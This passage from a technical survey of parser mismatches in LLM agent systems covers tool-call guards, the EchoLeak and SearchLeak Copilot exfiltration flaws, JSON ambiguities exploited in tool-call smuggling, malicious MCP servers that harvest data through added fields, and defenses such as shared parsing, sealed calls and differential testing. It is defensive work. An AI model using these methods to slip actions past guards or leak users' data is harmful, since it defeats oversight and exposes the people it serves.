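It's unclear why StepGuard held steady. StepGuard and TS-Guard were both trained on JSON, so JSON training alone can't explain the difference. StepGuard's training also included examples with the same context but different actions, which may have helped, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify the cause. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron normally judge whole plans or histories, and they performed poorly here even on JSON. Their results are therefore better evidence of instability than of how well they work in their usual role.

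Parsing the call before passing it to the guard was not enough. The four specialized guards other than TS-Guard receive a parsed record of the tool and its arguments instead of free text, and three of them still shifted. In the shell form, the record names the shell as the tool and stores the whole command as one argument, so the action that matters remains unparsed.

The prose form changed decisions by at most 3 points more than the placebo did in the seven guards that could read it, even though it looks less like JSON than Python does. The four guards that need a parsed record rejected it.

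Another test kept the JSON but removed the agent's explanation of what it was doing. The share of harmless AgentDojo actions that Claude blocked then fell by 3.2 points, because the explanation had repeated an attacker's injected instructions. AgentDoG's share rose by 11.9 points. The executor never uses this explanation, so a guard that relies on it is partly judging text that has no effect on the action. Guards need some evidence of an action's purpose, but the user's request may be a better source. On AgentHarm, removing the explanation made Gemini miss more unsafe actions only when the request was missing too.

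### What a parser can restore

Demirkiran and Ernstberger could remove the shift with a parser of about forty lines. It reads the Python or shell string, recovers the tool and arguments, and gives the guard the original JSON call. The guard then gets the same input as before, so the form of the action can't affect it.

This works because every rewritten string contains one call, in one fixed style, with all its values written out. Ordinary code has no such restrictions. A three-line program might rename every file in a folder without listing them, so which files it renames depends on what the folder contains when the program runs. Code can also choose between actions, build a name from several pieces or start another program. As with the halting problem, no general method can determine from the text what every program will do.

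A team can still use a parser for a small set of permitted commands and refuse everything else. If agents need loops and variables, the guard can instead check each tool call as the program makes it, when the values are known. CaMeL's interpreter works this way. However, if such a guard refuses the fifth call, the first four have already run. The program must also be written in a restricted language or run in a sandbox, because ordinary Python can open files without making a tool call.

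### Links in a Markdown answer

The same rule applies to an output filter, which checks a model's answer before a person or another program uses it. Chat applications often instruct models to write in Markdown, a notation that a display program converts into headings, links and images. The component behind the filter is then the display program, and the two can identify different parts of the same answer as links.

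This happened in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the case from public accounts. The security group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

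An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, it could follow the instructions and put private information into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had anticipated this and filtered out links to external sites, but Markdown has several ways to write a link. The address may follow the link's text or appear elsewhere in the document, according to the manual for Pandoc, a document converter. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the filter covered the usual form but not a less common one, which the display still turned into a link.

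The filter had the same gap for images. An application fetches images automatically, so the information could leave the company without a click.

Searching the answer for text that looks like a link is less reliable than parsing it. In the specification of CommonMark, a standardized version of Markdown, a parser first divides the document into blocks and collects the link addresses defined anywhere in it, then works out the links. A filter that examines one line at a time doesn't have the addresses defined on other lines, which the display will use.

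Adding the missing form to the filter closes the known gap, but the filter's author still has to know every form the display accepts, including those a later version may add. It is safer to parse the answer once with the display's own parser, check the address of every link and image in the resulting structure, and render the answer from that same structure. Reddy and Gujral, who ran no experiments, also recommend limiting answers to a small subset of Markdown and to approved sites.

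The check also has to finish before the display acts on the output. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another Copilot flaw, since patched, in which the browser displayed parts of an answer as they arrived but the output filter ran only after the answer was complete. This is an unusual time-of-check error, because the use came before the check. Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* documents a gateway that avoids this by holding a streamed answer until it is complete and then checking all of it, which makes the user wait longer for the first word. An application could reduce the wait by showing plain text immediately and adding links and images only after the check.

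### Three designs and their false alarms

These cases suggest three designs for a filter, each with its own blind spots.

| Design | What it can miss | Source of false alarms | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize, then filter | Conversions that the target makes and the normalizer doesn't; signs that the original was unusual | Different strings that become the same | A separate copy of the text |
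| Inspect raw and normalized text together | Meanings that appear only after parsing | Legitimate use of unusual characters; errors from either check | Up to twice the work |
| Filter the final parsed object | Harmful content in a permitted structure; changes made after the check | Legitimate values outside the permitted list | Waiting for complete input; keeping the parser in step with the target's |

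Normalizing first would have caught the full-width letters of 2007, and it takes little compute. There is some evidence that it also helps classifiers. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text with a normalizer that replaces lookalikes, removes accents and invisible format characters, and collapses spaces. Normalization helped when the detector was in use but hurt when applied to the training text, because it removed the altered examples from which the detector could learn. Detecting prompt injection is a different task, so a team should test its own filter with and without normalizing the training text.

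A normalizer this aggressive should run only on the filter's private copy of the text, because passing its output to the model would damage French and Persian text. Even in the private copy, removing accents makes a rule about *pêche* also match *péché*. If the target uses a particular Unicode normalization form, the filter should use the same one.

A filter that inspects both the raw and the normalized text can detect a misplaced invisible character, which normalization may remove, as well as the word it interrupted. Using both checks also raises more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and either can block, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they flag the same text. A rule that blocks every full-width letter would do much worse on Japanese documents, which routinely use those letters. The filter should therefore flag unusual characters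 in the raw text, but block only when they are misplaced or the normalized text breaks a rule. Inspecting both versions would not have exposed the link in EchoLeak, because the link was written in a form the filter didn't recognize, using ordinary characters that normalization would not have changed.

Filtering the parsed object would have exposed that link, and it avoids false alarms caused by differences in spelling. But it can still let through a harmful value that fits the rules. Copilot's display also allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request. The parsed address was accurate and on the list, but it didn't show where the data would end up. Strict lists also block ordinary links to outside sites, which some users need.

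This last design only works when the target has a parser, so it fits displays and tools but not the model's own reading of a document. For text going to a model, the best available option is usually to inspect the raw and normalized versions together and compare the limits and tokenizers as described above. The team can then measure false alarms separately for each language and document type, because the average rate over mostly English text can look low even when the filter blocks much of the Japanese text.

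## Parsing a tool call once and running what was approved

Checking a parsed object protects a system only if the component that acts uses the same object. Tool calls often don't meet this condition. Several programs parse the arguments between the model and the tool, and models usually write them in JSON, which lets parsers interpret the same text differently.

### The path of a tool call

To rename café.txt, a model might write the arguments `{"old": "café.txt", "new": "menu.txt"}`. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) describes the components that handle this text before and during the renaming.

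| Component | What it does to the arguments |
|---|---|
| Provider's API or inference server | Turns the model's text into a tool call; some return the arguments as raw text, others as a parsed object |
| Gateway | Translates between providers' formats and writes the JSON again |
| Client library and agent framework | Parse the call, look up the tool and often check the arguments against its schema |
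| Guard | Parses the call, approves or denies it, and logs the decision |
| Executor | Parses the call and puts the values into a path, command or query |

Each component may use a different JSON parser, and a component that rewrites the call resolves some ambiguities in its own way. For example, if a field name appears twice, many parsers keep one copy, and every later component receives only that copy.

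In the current version of MCP, a tool server can ask clients to repeat chosen arguments in HTTP headers, so that proxies and firewalls can read them without parsing the JSON (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). A firewall may then check the header while the tool uses the JSON, much as two web servers can rely on different length headers. To be safe, the tool server should refuse the call if the two copies differ.

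### What JSON leaves open

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the current JSON standard, describes the behavior of software that receives an object with repeated names as "unpredictable". Many parsers return only the last name/value pair, some return all of them, and others report an error. The table shows this gap and six others, using the example of a tool that prints copies of a menu.

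| Gap | Arguments | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | `{"copies": 1, "copies": 2}` | 1, 2, both, or an error |
| Letter case | `{"Copies": 2}` | 2 copies, or an unknown field |
| Number size | `{"order": 9007199254740993}` | The same number, 9007199254740992, or an error |
| Number written as text | `{"copies": "2"}` | The number 2, the text "2", or an error |
| Missing default | `{}`, when the schema gives a default of 1 | 1 copy, or no value |
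| Undeclared field | `{"copies": 2, "color": "red"}` | Color dropped, color passed on, or an error |
| Incomplete text | `{"copies": 1`, cut off inside 12 | 1 copy, unparsed text, or an error |

Letter case matters because parsers store their results differently. Some keep the names they find, so `Copies` and `copies` are separate fields. Go's standard parser can instead fill in a structure the programmer has declared, and it ignores case when matching names to fields.

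Many parsers store numbers in a 64-bit floating-point format that can't represent every large integer. Bray says such software will agree exactly on integers only up to 2⁵³ − 1 (9007199254740991). Above that, a guard may check one order number while the executor uses the one next to it.

A tool declares its arguments in JSON Schema, which can cause problems with missing defaults and undeclared fields. When the model leaves out a field, some programs fill in its default, while others only check the fields that are present. A schema also accepts fields it doesn't list unless it sets `additionalProperties` to false.

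The last row matters because providers often send a call in pieces. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut a stream inside the number 12, LangChain's partial-JSON parser returned 1, while stricter parsers reported an error. A guard should treat such a call as incomplete, as HTTP/1.1 servers do with a body shorter than its declared length, and wait for the whole call before deciding.

### CouchDB's two parsers

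The database CouchDB had two JSON parsers, one in Erlang and one in JavaScript. Each user's record has a `roles` field that determines what the user may do, and users can't assign roles to themselves. According to Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017), if a record contained the field twice, the database used the second copy to decide whether to accept the record and the first to determine the new user's rights. An ordinary user could therefore become an administrator.

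CouchDB 1.7.1 and 2.1.1 fixed the flaw by making the Erlang parser keep the last copy of a repeated name, as the JavaScript parser did. But the database still accepted repeated names. A proxy in front of CouchDB that kept the first copy would have agreed with the Erlang parser before the fix but disagreed with both parsers afterward.

### Repairs that moved the disagreement

MCP's official Go library had a similar problem in 2026. MCP messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for calling functions on another computer, and JSON-RPC requires exact field names. GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026) explains that the library used Go's standard parser and so accepted names with different capitalization. It also accepted the long s (ſ) in place of s, and the Kelvin sign (U+212A), which looks like a capital K, in place of k.

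A proxy that searched for exact names could therefore miss a field that the library would use. MCP's Python and TypeScript libraries would have rejected the same messages. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.1 out of 10.

Version 1.3.1 of the library fixed this in February by switching to the segmentio/encoding parser. Three weeks later, GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026) reported that the new parser ignored a null character, an invisible character with the value zero, at the end of a name. If a message contained a name both with and without the null character, the library used whichever came last. Version 1.4.1 adopted a corrected release of the parser.

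Envoy AI Gateway, a proxy between agents and tool servers, had a related flaw. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) says that the gateway could use the value of a field whose name had the wrong capitals instead of the value of the correctly named field. It then wrote a new message with that value under the correct name. A checker in front of the gateway could approve one tool while the server behind it received a request for another. Even a strict parser on the server could not have detected this, because the new message was valid. Version 0.6.0 fixed the flaw in May.

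The library's first repair was reasonable and removed the mismatch over capitals. But a new parser interprets some input differently, so it is inconsistent with a different set of components. Exact matching, which JSON-RPC requires, is also not enough for a guard if the executor behind it ignores case.

Rejecting ambiguous calls is safer than choosing one way to read them. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend refusing repeated names, names that contain null characters, names that differ only in case, and numbers that change when a program reads and rewrites them. The second version of Go's JSON package rejects repeated names and matches case exactly by default. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also set it to refuse unknown fields, it rejected all 22 of their test inputs with repeated or altered names.

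A gateway and a server can also read different amounts of the same call. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) reported that agentgateway, an open-source gateway, checked only the first part of a long request against its policies but forwarded all of it. Since version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the full text can't run if the text exceeds the gateway's size limit. A "deny" rule that can't run doesn't block anything, so the documentation recommends "allow" or "require" rules for such cases.

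### How often parsers and schemas disagree

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz measured how common these differences are by giving the same bytes to twelve parser configurations and five schema validators. They also collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 public MCP servers.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
| 55 pairs of deployed parsers, on 22 inputs with repeated or altered names | 43 pairs disagreed on at least one input |
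| Two official MCP libraries, on number and type inputs | One accepted and the other rejected 21 of the 22 inputs that either accepted |
| All pairs of parsers, on 3 inputs with escapes | No disagreements |
| 4,693 distinct tool schemas | 558 (11.9%) gave different arguments or verdicts in different components |

The first two results come from inputs designed to expose differences, and ordinary inputs caused no differences in any pair. The results show that most pairs of parsers can be made to disagree, not that most calls go wrong. The two MCP libraries, which the study doesn't name because its reports to maintainers are still open, agreed on all 22 inputs with repeated or altered names. A team that tested only those inputs would have wrongly concluded that the libraries were interchangeable.

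The schema result is closer to everyday use. For 17 of the 558 schemas, the validators disagreed about whether the schema was valid. With the other 541, the executor received different arguments depending on whether some component filled in defaults. This difference can arise when a model omits an optional field, as models often do. Given a tool with one such field, five of six commercial models omitted it in all 40 of their calls. OpenAI's strict mode, which forces a model's output to follow the schema, always produced complete calls.

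All the surveyed schemas accepted undeclared fields at the top level, and 99.8% of the tools didn't state which version of JSON Schema they used. MCP specifies a default version for that case, but Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz report that each library applies its own.

### From disagreement to unapproved action

To find out which disagreements can defeat a guard, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built attacks on a code-running tool and on tasks based on AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. They assumed the attacker controlled a component on the call's path, such as a gateway, and could alter the bytes before the guard read them.

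They call this tool-call smuggling, after HTTP request smuggling. In three attacks, the executor did something the guard had not approved. It canceled another customer's reservation, ran an extra shell command, and created a file whose name the guard's rules forbade. Each time, the audit log showed only the call the guard had approved. The reservations and files were test data, and the components behaved as their documentation described.

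Control of a gateway is a lot to assume of an attacker. A more common attacker is an outsider who can only write a document that the model reads, and whose text reaches the tool call only if the model copies it. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested what ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen would copy.

No model put a repeated or altered field name into the call itself, even when the document asked for exact copying. For repeated names, only three models provide evidence, because the other services parse or rewrite calls before returning them, which hides the raw output. Those three models had 195 trials in total, so the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The forbidden file attack also failed. In 100 calls that included some form of the attacker's file name, the guard either blocked the name or allowed a harmless one.

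Some tools accept JSON text, such as a settings file, as a single string argument and then parse it. Models copied such text almost exactly, preserving a name with changed capitals in 82 of 84 calls and an escaped file name in 72 of 84. When the researchers replayed these calls, the changed capitals led a Python guard and a Go executor to use different values, and the escaped name passed a guard that searched the raw text.

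A model can copy text from a document without following the document's instructions. In one test, Qwen3.8-27B never followed the document's instruction but copied its escaped text in 19 of 25 trials. Llama-3.3-70B followed the instruction every time and never copied the escaped text. A low rate of following injected instructions therefore doesn't show that a model will keep an outsider's characters out of its tool calls.

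Models also fill in the fields that a schema declares, which an attacker who runs a tool server can exploit. When such a server imitated a familiar file tool and added one field, three models put the name of the user's computer into that field in 29 of 30 trials. The guard had looked up the genuine tool's schema by name. That schema allowed undeclared fields, so the guard approved the calls, and its log omitted the added field. When the researchers set the genuine schema to refuse undeclared fields, the guard denied every call that included the added field.

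A guard should look up the approved schema by the tool's name together with a server identity that the team has assigned. According to the MCP specification, tool names need to be unique only within one server, and the name a server gives itself may not be unique either.

### Comparing the defenses

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also generated 7,412 inputs that combined unusual names, values and numbers, and tried several defenses against them. In one pairing, the guard kept the first copy of a repeated name and the executor used Python's standard parser, which keeps the last.

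| Defense | Inputs that ran the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| None | 361 |
| Strict validation against the schema | 352 |
| Guard parses once but forwards the original bytes | 361 |
| Shared parse | 0 |

Only about 5% of the inputs worked in this pairing even without a defense, but an attacker who knows which parsers a system uses needs just one that works.

Strict validation stopped only nine of them. A validator usually examines an object that a parser has already built, and by then only one copy of a repeated name remains, which may be valid. Parsing once at the guard made no difference here because the executor parsed the original bytes again instead of using the guard's result.

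Comparing two parsers' results worked better in a smaller test. It stopped all the repeated names, but it detected the name altered with a null character only when one of the two parsers had that flaw. It never helped a guard that searched raw text for a forbidden word, because both parsers decoded the escape the same way. So this defense works only if it compares every reading that matters, including the guard's own.

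A provider's strict mode makes the model's own calls complete, but it can't stop a gateway from changing them later or control what a malicious tool server puts in its schema.

### The parts of the shared parse

The shared parse gives the guard and the executor one object in place of two readings:

1. Parse the original bytes once, including any argument that the operator has marked as JSON text.
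2. Keep only the fields in the approved schema, at every level, and fill in the defaults.
3. Give the resulting call to the guard.
4. If the guard approves it, give the same object to the executor. If the executor runs elsewhere, write the object in a canonical form and seal it together with the call's ID.
5. Have the executor check the seal before parsing, run the call only under that ID, and seal the result.

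Keeping only approved fields removed the extra field that the imitation file tool had added. The attacker's server rejected the call because the field was missing, so the attack failed visibly. This step also protects executors with flawed parsers. For example, a field name that ends in a null character isn't in the schema, so the step removes it before an executor can read it as the same name without the null.

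Across a network, the executor has to parse the approved call again. This is safe only if the bytes allow one reading, which is the purpose of canonical JSON. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS). It forbids repeated names, removes spaces between elements, sorts the fields and gives every number and string one spelling. For example, the arguments `{ "old": "caf\u00E9.txt", "new": "menu.txt" }` become:

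```
{"new":"menu.txt","old":"café.txt"}
```

JCS limits numbers to the 64-bit floating-point format and recommends writing longer integers as strings. It doesn't normalize Unicode, so the two spellings of café.txt remain different and the guard still needs its own way to compare them. RFC 8785, which defines JCS, is informational and not an official internet standard, though several open-source implementations exist.

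A canonical form can't show whether the first parser interpreted the input correctly. Envoy AI Gateway, for example, sent a clean message with the wrong tool name. The guard therefore has to check the object the system will send, not an earlier version of it.

The seal is a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the guard and executor share that key. If anyone changes the call on the way, the seal no longer matches. If the executor checks the seal before parsing, its parser never handles altered bytes. When a JCS signature is inside the JSON, the receiver has to parse the message to find it.

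The call ID also helps prevent the executor from running a different call from the one the guard approved. A model's response can contain several calls, each with an ID that links it to its result. In one test, the guard approved calls by their position in the response while the executor looked them up by ID. A deletion that the guard had denied ran in 10 of 18 runs. With the shared parse, it never ran. Guan found a comparable error in agentgateway, which could apply one route's access policy while sending a call over another route's connection. Version 1.4.0 checks that the policy and the connection belong together.

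Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz then removed the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed.

| Part removed | What got through |
|---|---|
| Dropping undeclared fields | 48 of 7,412 inputs, on the parser with the null-character flaw |
| Dropping them below the top level | 48 of 7,412 nested inputs, on the same parser |
| Parsing JSON text inside arguments | Up to 148 of 7,412 inputs, and all 154 altered names and escapes that models had copied |
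| The seal on calls | Every altered name and escape that an attacker inserted on the way, on five of six executors |
| The seal on results | 16 of 18 forged results |

### Costs and limits

The shared parse blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls, and it filled in a default that 200 of them had left out. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because six models made all the calls to only four simple tools, and real tools can have large, nested schemas. A tool that relies on a field missing from its schema would also stop working, and all the surveyed schemas allow such fields.

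The tested version doesn't check types or follow `oneOf` and `anyOf`, the parts of JSON Schema that describe alternatives, so a team still needs a validator. It parses JSON inside a string argument only where an operator has marked that argument. None of the surveyed schemas includes such a mark, and 24 tools mention the format only in their descriptions, so somebody has to read the descriptions and mark the arguments by hand.

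The seal can't stop an attacker who has the key. It also can't stop someone from resending an approved call within the permitted time, unless the executor keeps a record of the calls it has run. The executor also has to check the seal, which a team can't arrange on someone else's server. The team can still send that server the canonical version of the approved call, which removes most of the ambiguity.

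A system that runs the guard and the tool in one process needs much less of this. It can parse the call once and pass the same object to both, without a seal. This design is the easiest to get right, and it fits most small assistants.

### Shell commands that change after approval

The shared parse ends at the executor, but some executors pass a string to a shell, which parses it again. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that putting commands in shell strings makes some guards less accurate. The command can also change before it reaches the program, even without an attack.

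*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls that six developers' coding agents made on Windows over eleven weeks. Each call passed through a wrapper, a shell and the operating system before the program received its arguments. Any of these steps could remove quotation marks, merge backslashes or cut off the end. For example, `print("menu")` might reach Python as `print(menu)`, which means something different.

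The researchers replayed each command with a harmless program in place of the real one and recorded what arrived. They then parsed the original and received versions with the receiver's own parser, because two different strings can represent the same command.

In Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% of the 7,491 calls with features that put them at risk, such as backslash pairs, multi-line text or great length, were changed. Across all shell calls in the collection, including PowerShell calls, the figure was about 2.5%. When the Bash tool merged backslashes, 80.7% of the altered commands ran without reporting an error. In those cases, the agent, the user and the log would all have the original command, although the computer had run a different one.

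The problem depends heavily on the system. On Linux, none of 161,214 calls from OpenAI's coding agent Codex changed, because Codex passes the command to the shell as a single argument. Agents that type commands into an interactive terminal did change some calls on Linux. Each of the ten agent programs in the study changed at least one call on some system.

When a command is changed after the model writes it and then fails, the error message usually reads as if the agent had written it incorrectly. Of 426 commands that failed with a parsing error, 306 had been correct when the model wrote them. Models often respond by rewriting a correct command, which wastes time and may introduce a real mistake. In a sample of 102 failures, a language model that read the agents' records attributed 97 to the agent, although human reviewers traced 56 to the path between the model and execution.

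Yang and colleagues' repair tool, INTACT, sends the command through a channel that the faulty step doesn't parse, such as a file, or refuses to run it. When they replayed 173 failed benchmark runs that contained a changed call, 137 succeeded after the repair. None of 187 failed runs without a changed call did, so the repair evidently fixed the command's path rather than the agents' own errors. Adding quotation marks to every argument repaired only 3 of 30 deliberately introduced faults, because the next parser could change the new marks too.

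This repair creates a new checking problem. If the agent runs a short instruction to load a file, a guard that checks only that instruction can't evaluate the command in the file. Yang and colleagues therefore apply the permission rules to the original command. The guard's approval then covers what runs, as long as nothing changes the file between approval and execution.

### What to show a person who approves calls

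Under MCP, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and applications should show the inputs before sending them, but each application designs its own screen. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out that a person who approves a call depends on whichever component prepared the screen. Showing the raw JSON doesn't solve this, because people easily overlook a repeated name or an escaped letter. A screen built only from the approved schema doesn't solve it either, because it leaves out any field that a malicious server has added.

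Besides marking hidden characters, the screen should show the executor's call after parsing, with the defaults filled in, and list anything that the system has removed. For a request to rename a file, it might contain the following:

| On the screen | Why the person needs it |
|---|---|
| Server: office files; tool: `rename_file` | Two servers can offer tools with the same name |
| Old name: café.txt, with a note that é is e plus U+0301 | The other spelling may be a different file |
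| New name: menu.txt | |
| Replace an existing file: no (default) | The model left this out, but the executor will use it |
| Removed: `color` | The approved schema has no such field |

For a shell command, the approval screen should list the program and each argument separately, as the program will receive them, because one long line hides where an argument ends.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built an approval system along these lines. Its screen shows each value's type and never displays two different calls the same way. The system ties the approval to a short code computed from the action's canonical form, so changing the action invalidates the approval. They also checked ten existing agent systems and found one in which a program could still substitute a different action after the person had approved the first, even in versions newer than those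 the published warning listed as vulnerable.

The system also limits how many approval requests a person can receive. An application can reduce the number further by asking only about calls that delete, send or pay for something, and leaving harmless calls to an automatic guard.

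## Testing components against each other and logging what ran

Before release, a team can give the guard and the executor the same input and compare how they parse it, to check that the executor will run the call the guard approved. After release, logging both parsed results can reveal mismatches that testing missed.

### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more programs and examines any difference in the results. The parse tree comparison that Sassaman and colleagues proposed is one form of it. The method's main advantage is that nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. If a guard reads a call as a request for one copy of a menu and the executor reads it as a request for two, the team has a problem whichever is correct.

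Different programs return their results in different forms, so the test has to convert them to a common form before comparing them. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz put a thin wrapper around each tool-call parser. The wrapper passes the raw bytes to the parser's real code and writes out the resulting call with its fields sorted and each value labelled with its type. Without the labels, the number 2 and the text "2" could look the same. The program that compares the results does no parsing, so it can't introduce parsing errors.

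For the menu tool, a comparison might end in any of these ways:

| Guard | Executor | Result | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 1 copy | Agreement | None |
| 1 copy | 2 copies | Disagreement | The executor does something the guard didn't approve |
| Rejects | 2 copies | Split | The guard refuses a call that would have worked |
| 1 copy | Rejects | Split | The approved call fails |

Disagreements are usually more dangerous than splits, but a split can also cause harm. *Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a caching proxy that treated two spellings of a web address as the same page, while the server behind it rejected one of them. The proxy stored the error and showed it to visitors who used the other spelling.

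Splits matter most when accepting the input is itself the security decision, as it is for website certificates.

### Frankencerts

*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) tested the libraries that programs use to check certificates. Random strings were useless as test inputs because almost none would parse as a certificate. So the researchers collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet and recombined their parts into 8,127,600 artificial ones, which they called frankencerts.

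The generator took each field from a different certificate and chose rare extension values as often as common ones. Because the parts from real certificates all followed the standard, the researchers also added artificial parts that broke its rules. A test input has to be valid enough to reach the code under test, so they could not randomize everything. Every library stopped before reaching the other checks unless each certificate named the one above it as its issuer.

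The libraries should have agreed on every certificate, but the researchers found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement, which they traced to 15 root causes. Some differences were harmless because the standard left the behavior open, but others were serious. The GnuTLS library, for example, was supposed to accept an old type of certificate only from authorities already on the user's computer, but because two settings didn't match, it accepted such certificates from any authority, including a fake one.

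None of the real certificates triggered this bug. GnuTLS's own tests didn't trigger it either, and none of the 51 certificates they used were of the old type. The largest test suite among the libraries had only 64 certificates. MatrixSSL had a similar flaw even though it had passed a US government certification.

Brubaker and colleagues also compared the reasons libraries reported for rejecting a certificate. When a certificate had both expired and come from an untrusted source, one library reported only that it had expired, a warning that people often ignore. If a person can override a guard's decision, tests of the guard should also compare its explanations.

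This method can't detect a mistake that all the programs share. Shared mistakes are more likely when two components use the same parsing library, because both will repeat the library's errors.

### Testing web servers

T-Reqs, a 2021 tool, applies differential testing to HTTP request smuggling. According to The Daily Swig's *A new tool discovers novel HTTP request smuggling techniques*, it generates requests from a grammar, alters them, and sends each altered request to two servers. Earlier work focused on the two length headers, but T-Reqs varies every part of a request. Its developers tested combinations of ten popular proxies and servers and found many new vulnerabilities. Several vendors then adopted it for internal testing.

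Jabiyev and colleagues later compared T-Reqs with their newer tool, Gudifu. T-Reqs generates requests without knowing how a server handles them, while Gudifu tracks which parts of the server's code each request reaches and builds on those that reach new parts. In twelve-hour runs on six proxies, T-Reqs found two kinds of disagreement about request bodies. Gudifu found the same two and four more. The comparison used one run of each tool, and the inputs are partly random, so the size of Gudifu's advantage is uncertain. Unlike T-Reqs, Gudifu needs the server's source code.

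The number of test inputs can overstate how thorough a test was. In the Gudifu experiment, 6,737,538 requests got through at least one proxy, but only 45,633 (0.7%) got through two or more, so the researchers could compare proxies only on that share. A team should therefore count the inputs that both components processed.

The choice of what to compare also matters. T-Reqs compared only request bodies, which would have missed a serious flaw in the proxy HAProxy. For one malformed request, HAProxy and another proxy forwarded bodies of the same length, but HAProxy dropped the header stating that length. The server behind it could then treat the body as a new request. HAProxy's developers released an emergency fix.

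Even a full comparison of the forwarded requests can mislead a tester. Apache Traffic Server checked its access rules before removing an extra slash from a path, so a request with the extra slash got past a rule that blocked the normal path. The forwarded request then contained the normal path, as if the rule should have blocked it. The developers have since fixed this. A test has to record how a component interpreted its input when it made its decision, which may differ from the text it passes on.

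The last component in the chain needs the same attention. In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) tested how proxies change requests and also how the answering servers interpret them. They reported more than 100 parsing bugs and judged 39 exploitable. Developers have fixed 68 of the bugs. In an LLM pipeline, the executor corresponds to the answering server.

### Finding a difference from outside

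A tester can't put a wrapper around a component that runs on someone else's computer. Kettle's 2025 tool looks for disagreements between the servers of a live website using only the responses that come back. It sends one header in several versions: under its real name and a meaningless name, and with each name written normally and irregularly. One site gave these results for the header that names the website:

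| Header name | How the test wrote it | Response code |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Normally | 200 |
| Meaningless | Normally | 503 |
| Real | Irregularly | 400 |
| Meaningless | Irregularly | 503 |

The third response should have matched the first if both servers had recognized the irregular header, or the second if neither had. It matched neither response, which is strong evidence that only one server recognized the header. The fourth request is a control showing that irregular writing alone doesn't produce the new response. The meaning of the codes doesn't matter, as long as they differ.

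With the provider's permission, a team could test a hosted tool gateway the same way, using a known field and an invented one.

Testing components against each other works better than trying an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. Kettle notes that the older attack-based tests can fail on a vulnerable site even when no firewall recognizes them, because the site lacks the page they request or because the result depends on timing. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that two components agree.

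### A procedure for a team's own components

Teams can see far more of the components they run themselves. They can test them as follows:

1. Choose the pairs of components on which a security decision depends.
2. Put a thin wrapper around each component and give it the same settings as in production.
3. Generate inputs from the specification, covering every choice it leaves open.
4. Add ordinary calls as controls.
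5. Fix the exact version of every component and record it.
6. Group the differences by cause, and save a small example of each.
7. Repeat the tests after every upgrade or change of settings.

The first step saves the most work. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, which gives the 55 pairs for 11 components. But one guard in front of three executors needs only three of the six possible comparisons, because the executors don't have to agree with each other. If a gateway rewrites calls between the guard and an executor, the test has to send the input through the gateway too.

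A few inputs are enough if they cover the gaps in the specification. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz needed only 22 inputs to find a disagreement in most pairs of tool-call parsers. Real calls from the team's own system are also useful starting points, but they rarely break rules, so the generator has to add parts that break them.

The controls should produce no differences. If they do, either the wrapper is faulty or the mismatch already affects ordinary users.

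Generators usually start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same inputs. Reusing a seed makes a failure easy to repeat but doesn't test any new inputs. A team can run a fixed set of seeds before each release and new seeds overnight, and record every seed it uses.

Rerunning saved tests and trying new inputs are both necessary after an upgrade. Tests saved from the capital-letter bug in MCP's Go library would have missed the null-character bug in its replacement parser, but new inputs with unusual characters in their field names could have exposed it.

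### Properties to test

Some rules apply to one component or to the whole path of a call, so testing them doesn't require a second parser for comparison. A property test generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for each.

| Property | Test | Earlier failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization is idempotent | Normalize each string twice and check that the second run changes nothing | Spotify's usernames |
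| A round trip loses nothing | Write a value out, read it back, and compare it with the original | Long order numbers that change by one |
| The parser rejects ambiguous input | Send repeated names and check for an error | CouchDB's `roles` field |
| The executor runs the approved object | Record both objects and compare them | The deletion that ran after a guard had denied it |

Besides single code points, an idempotence test should include short random sequences, because some rules depend on neighboring characters.

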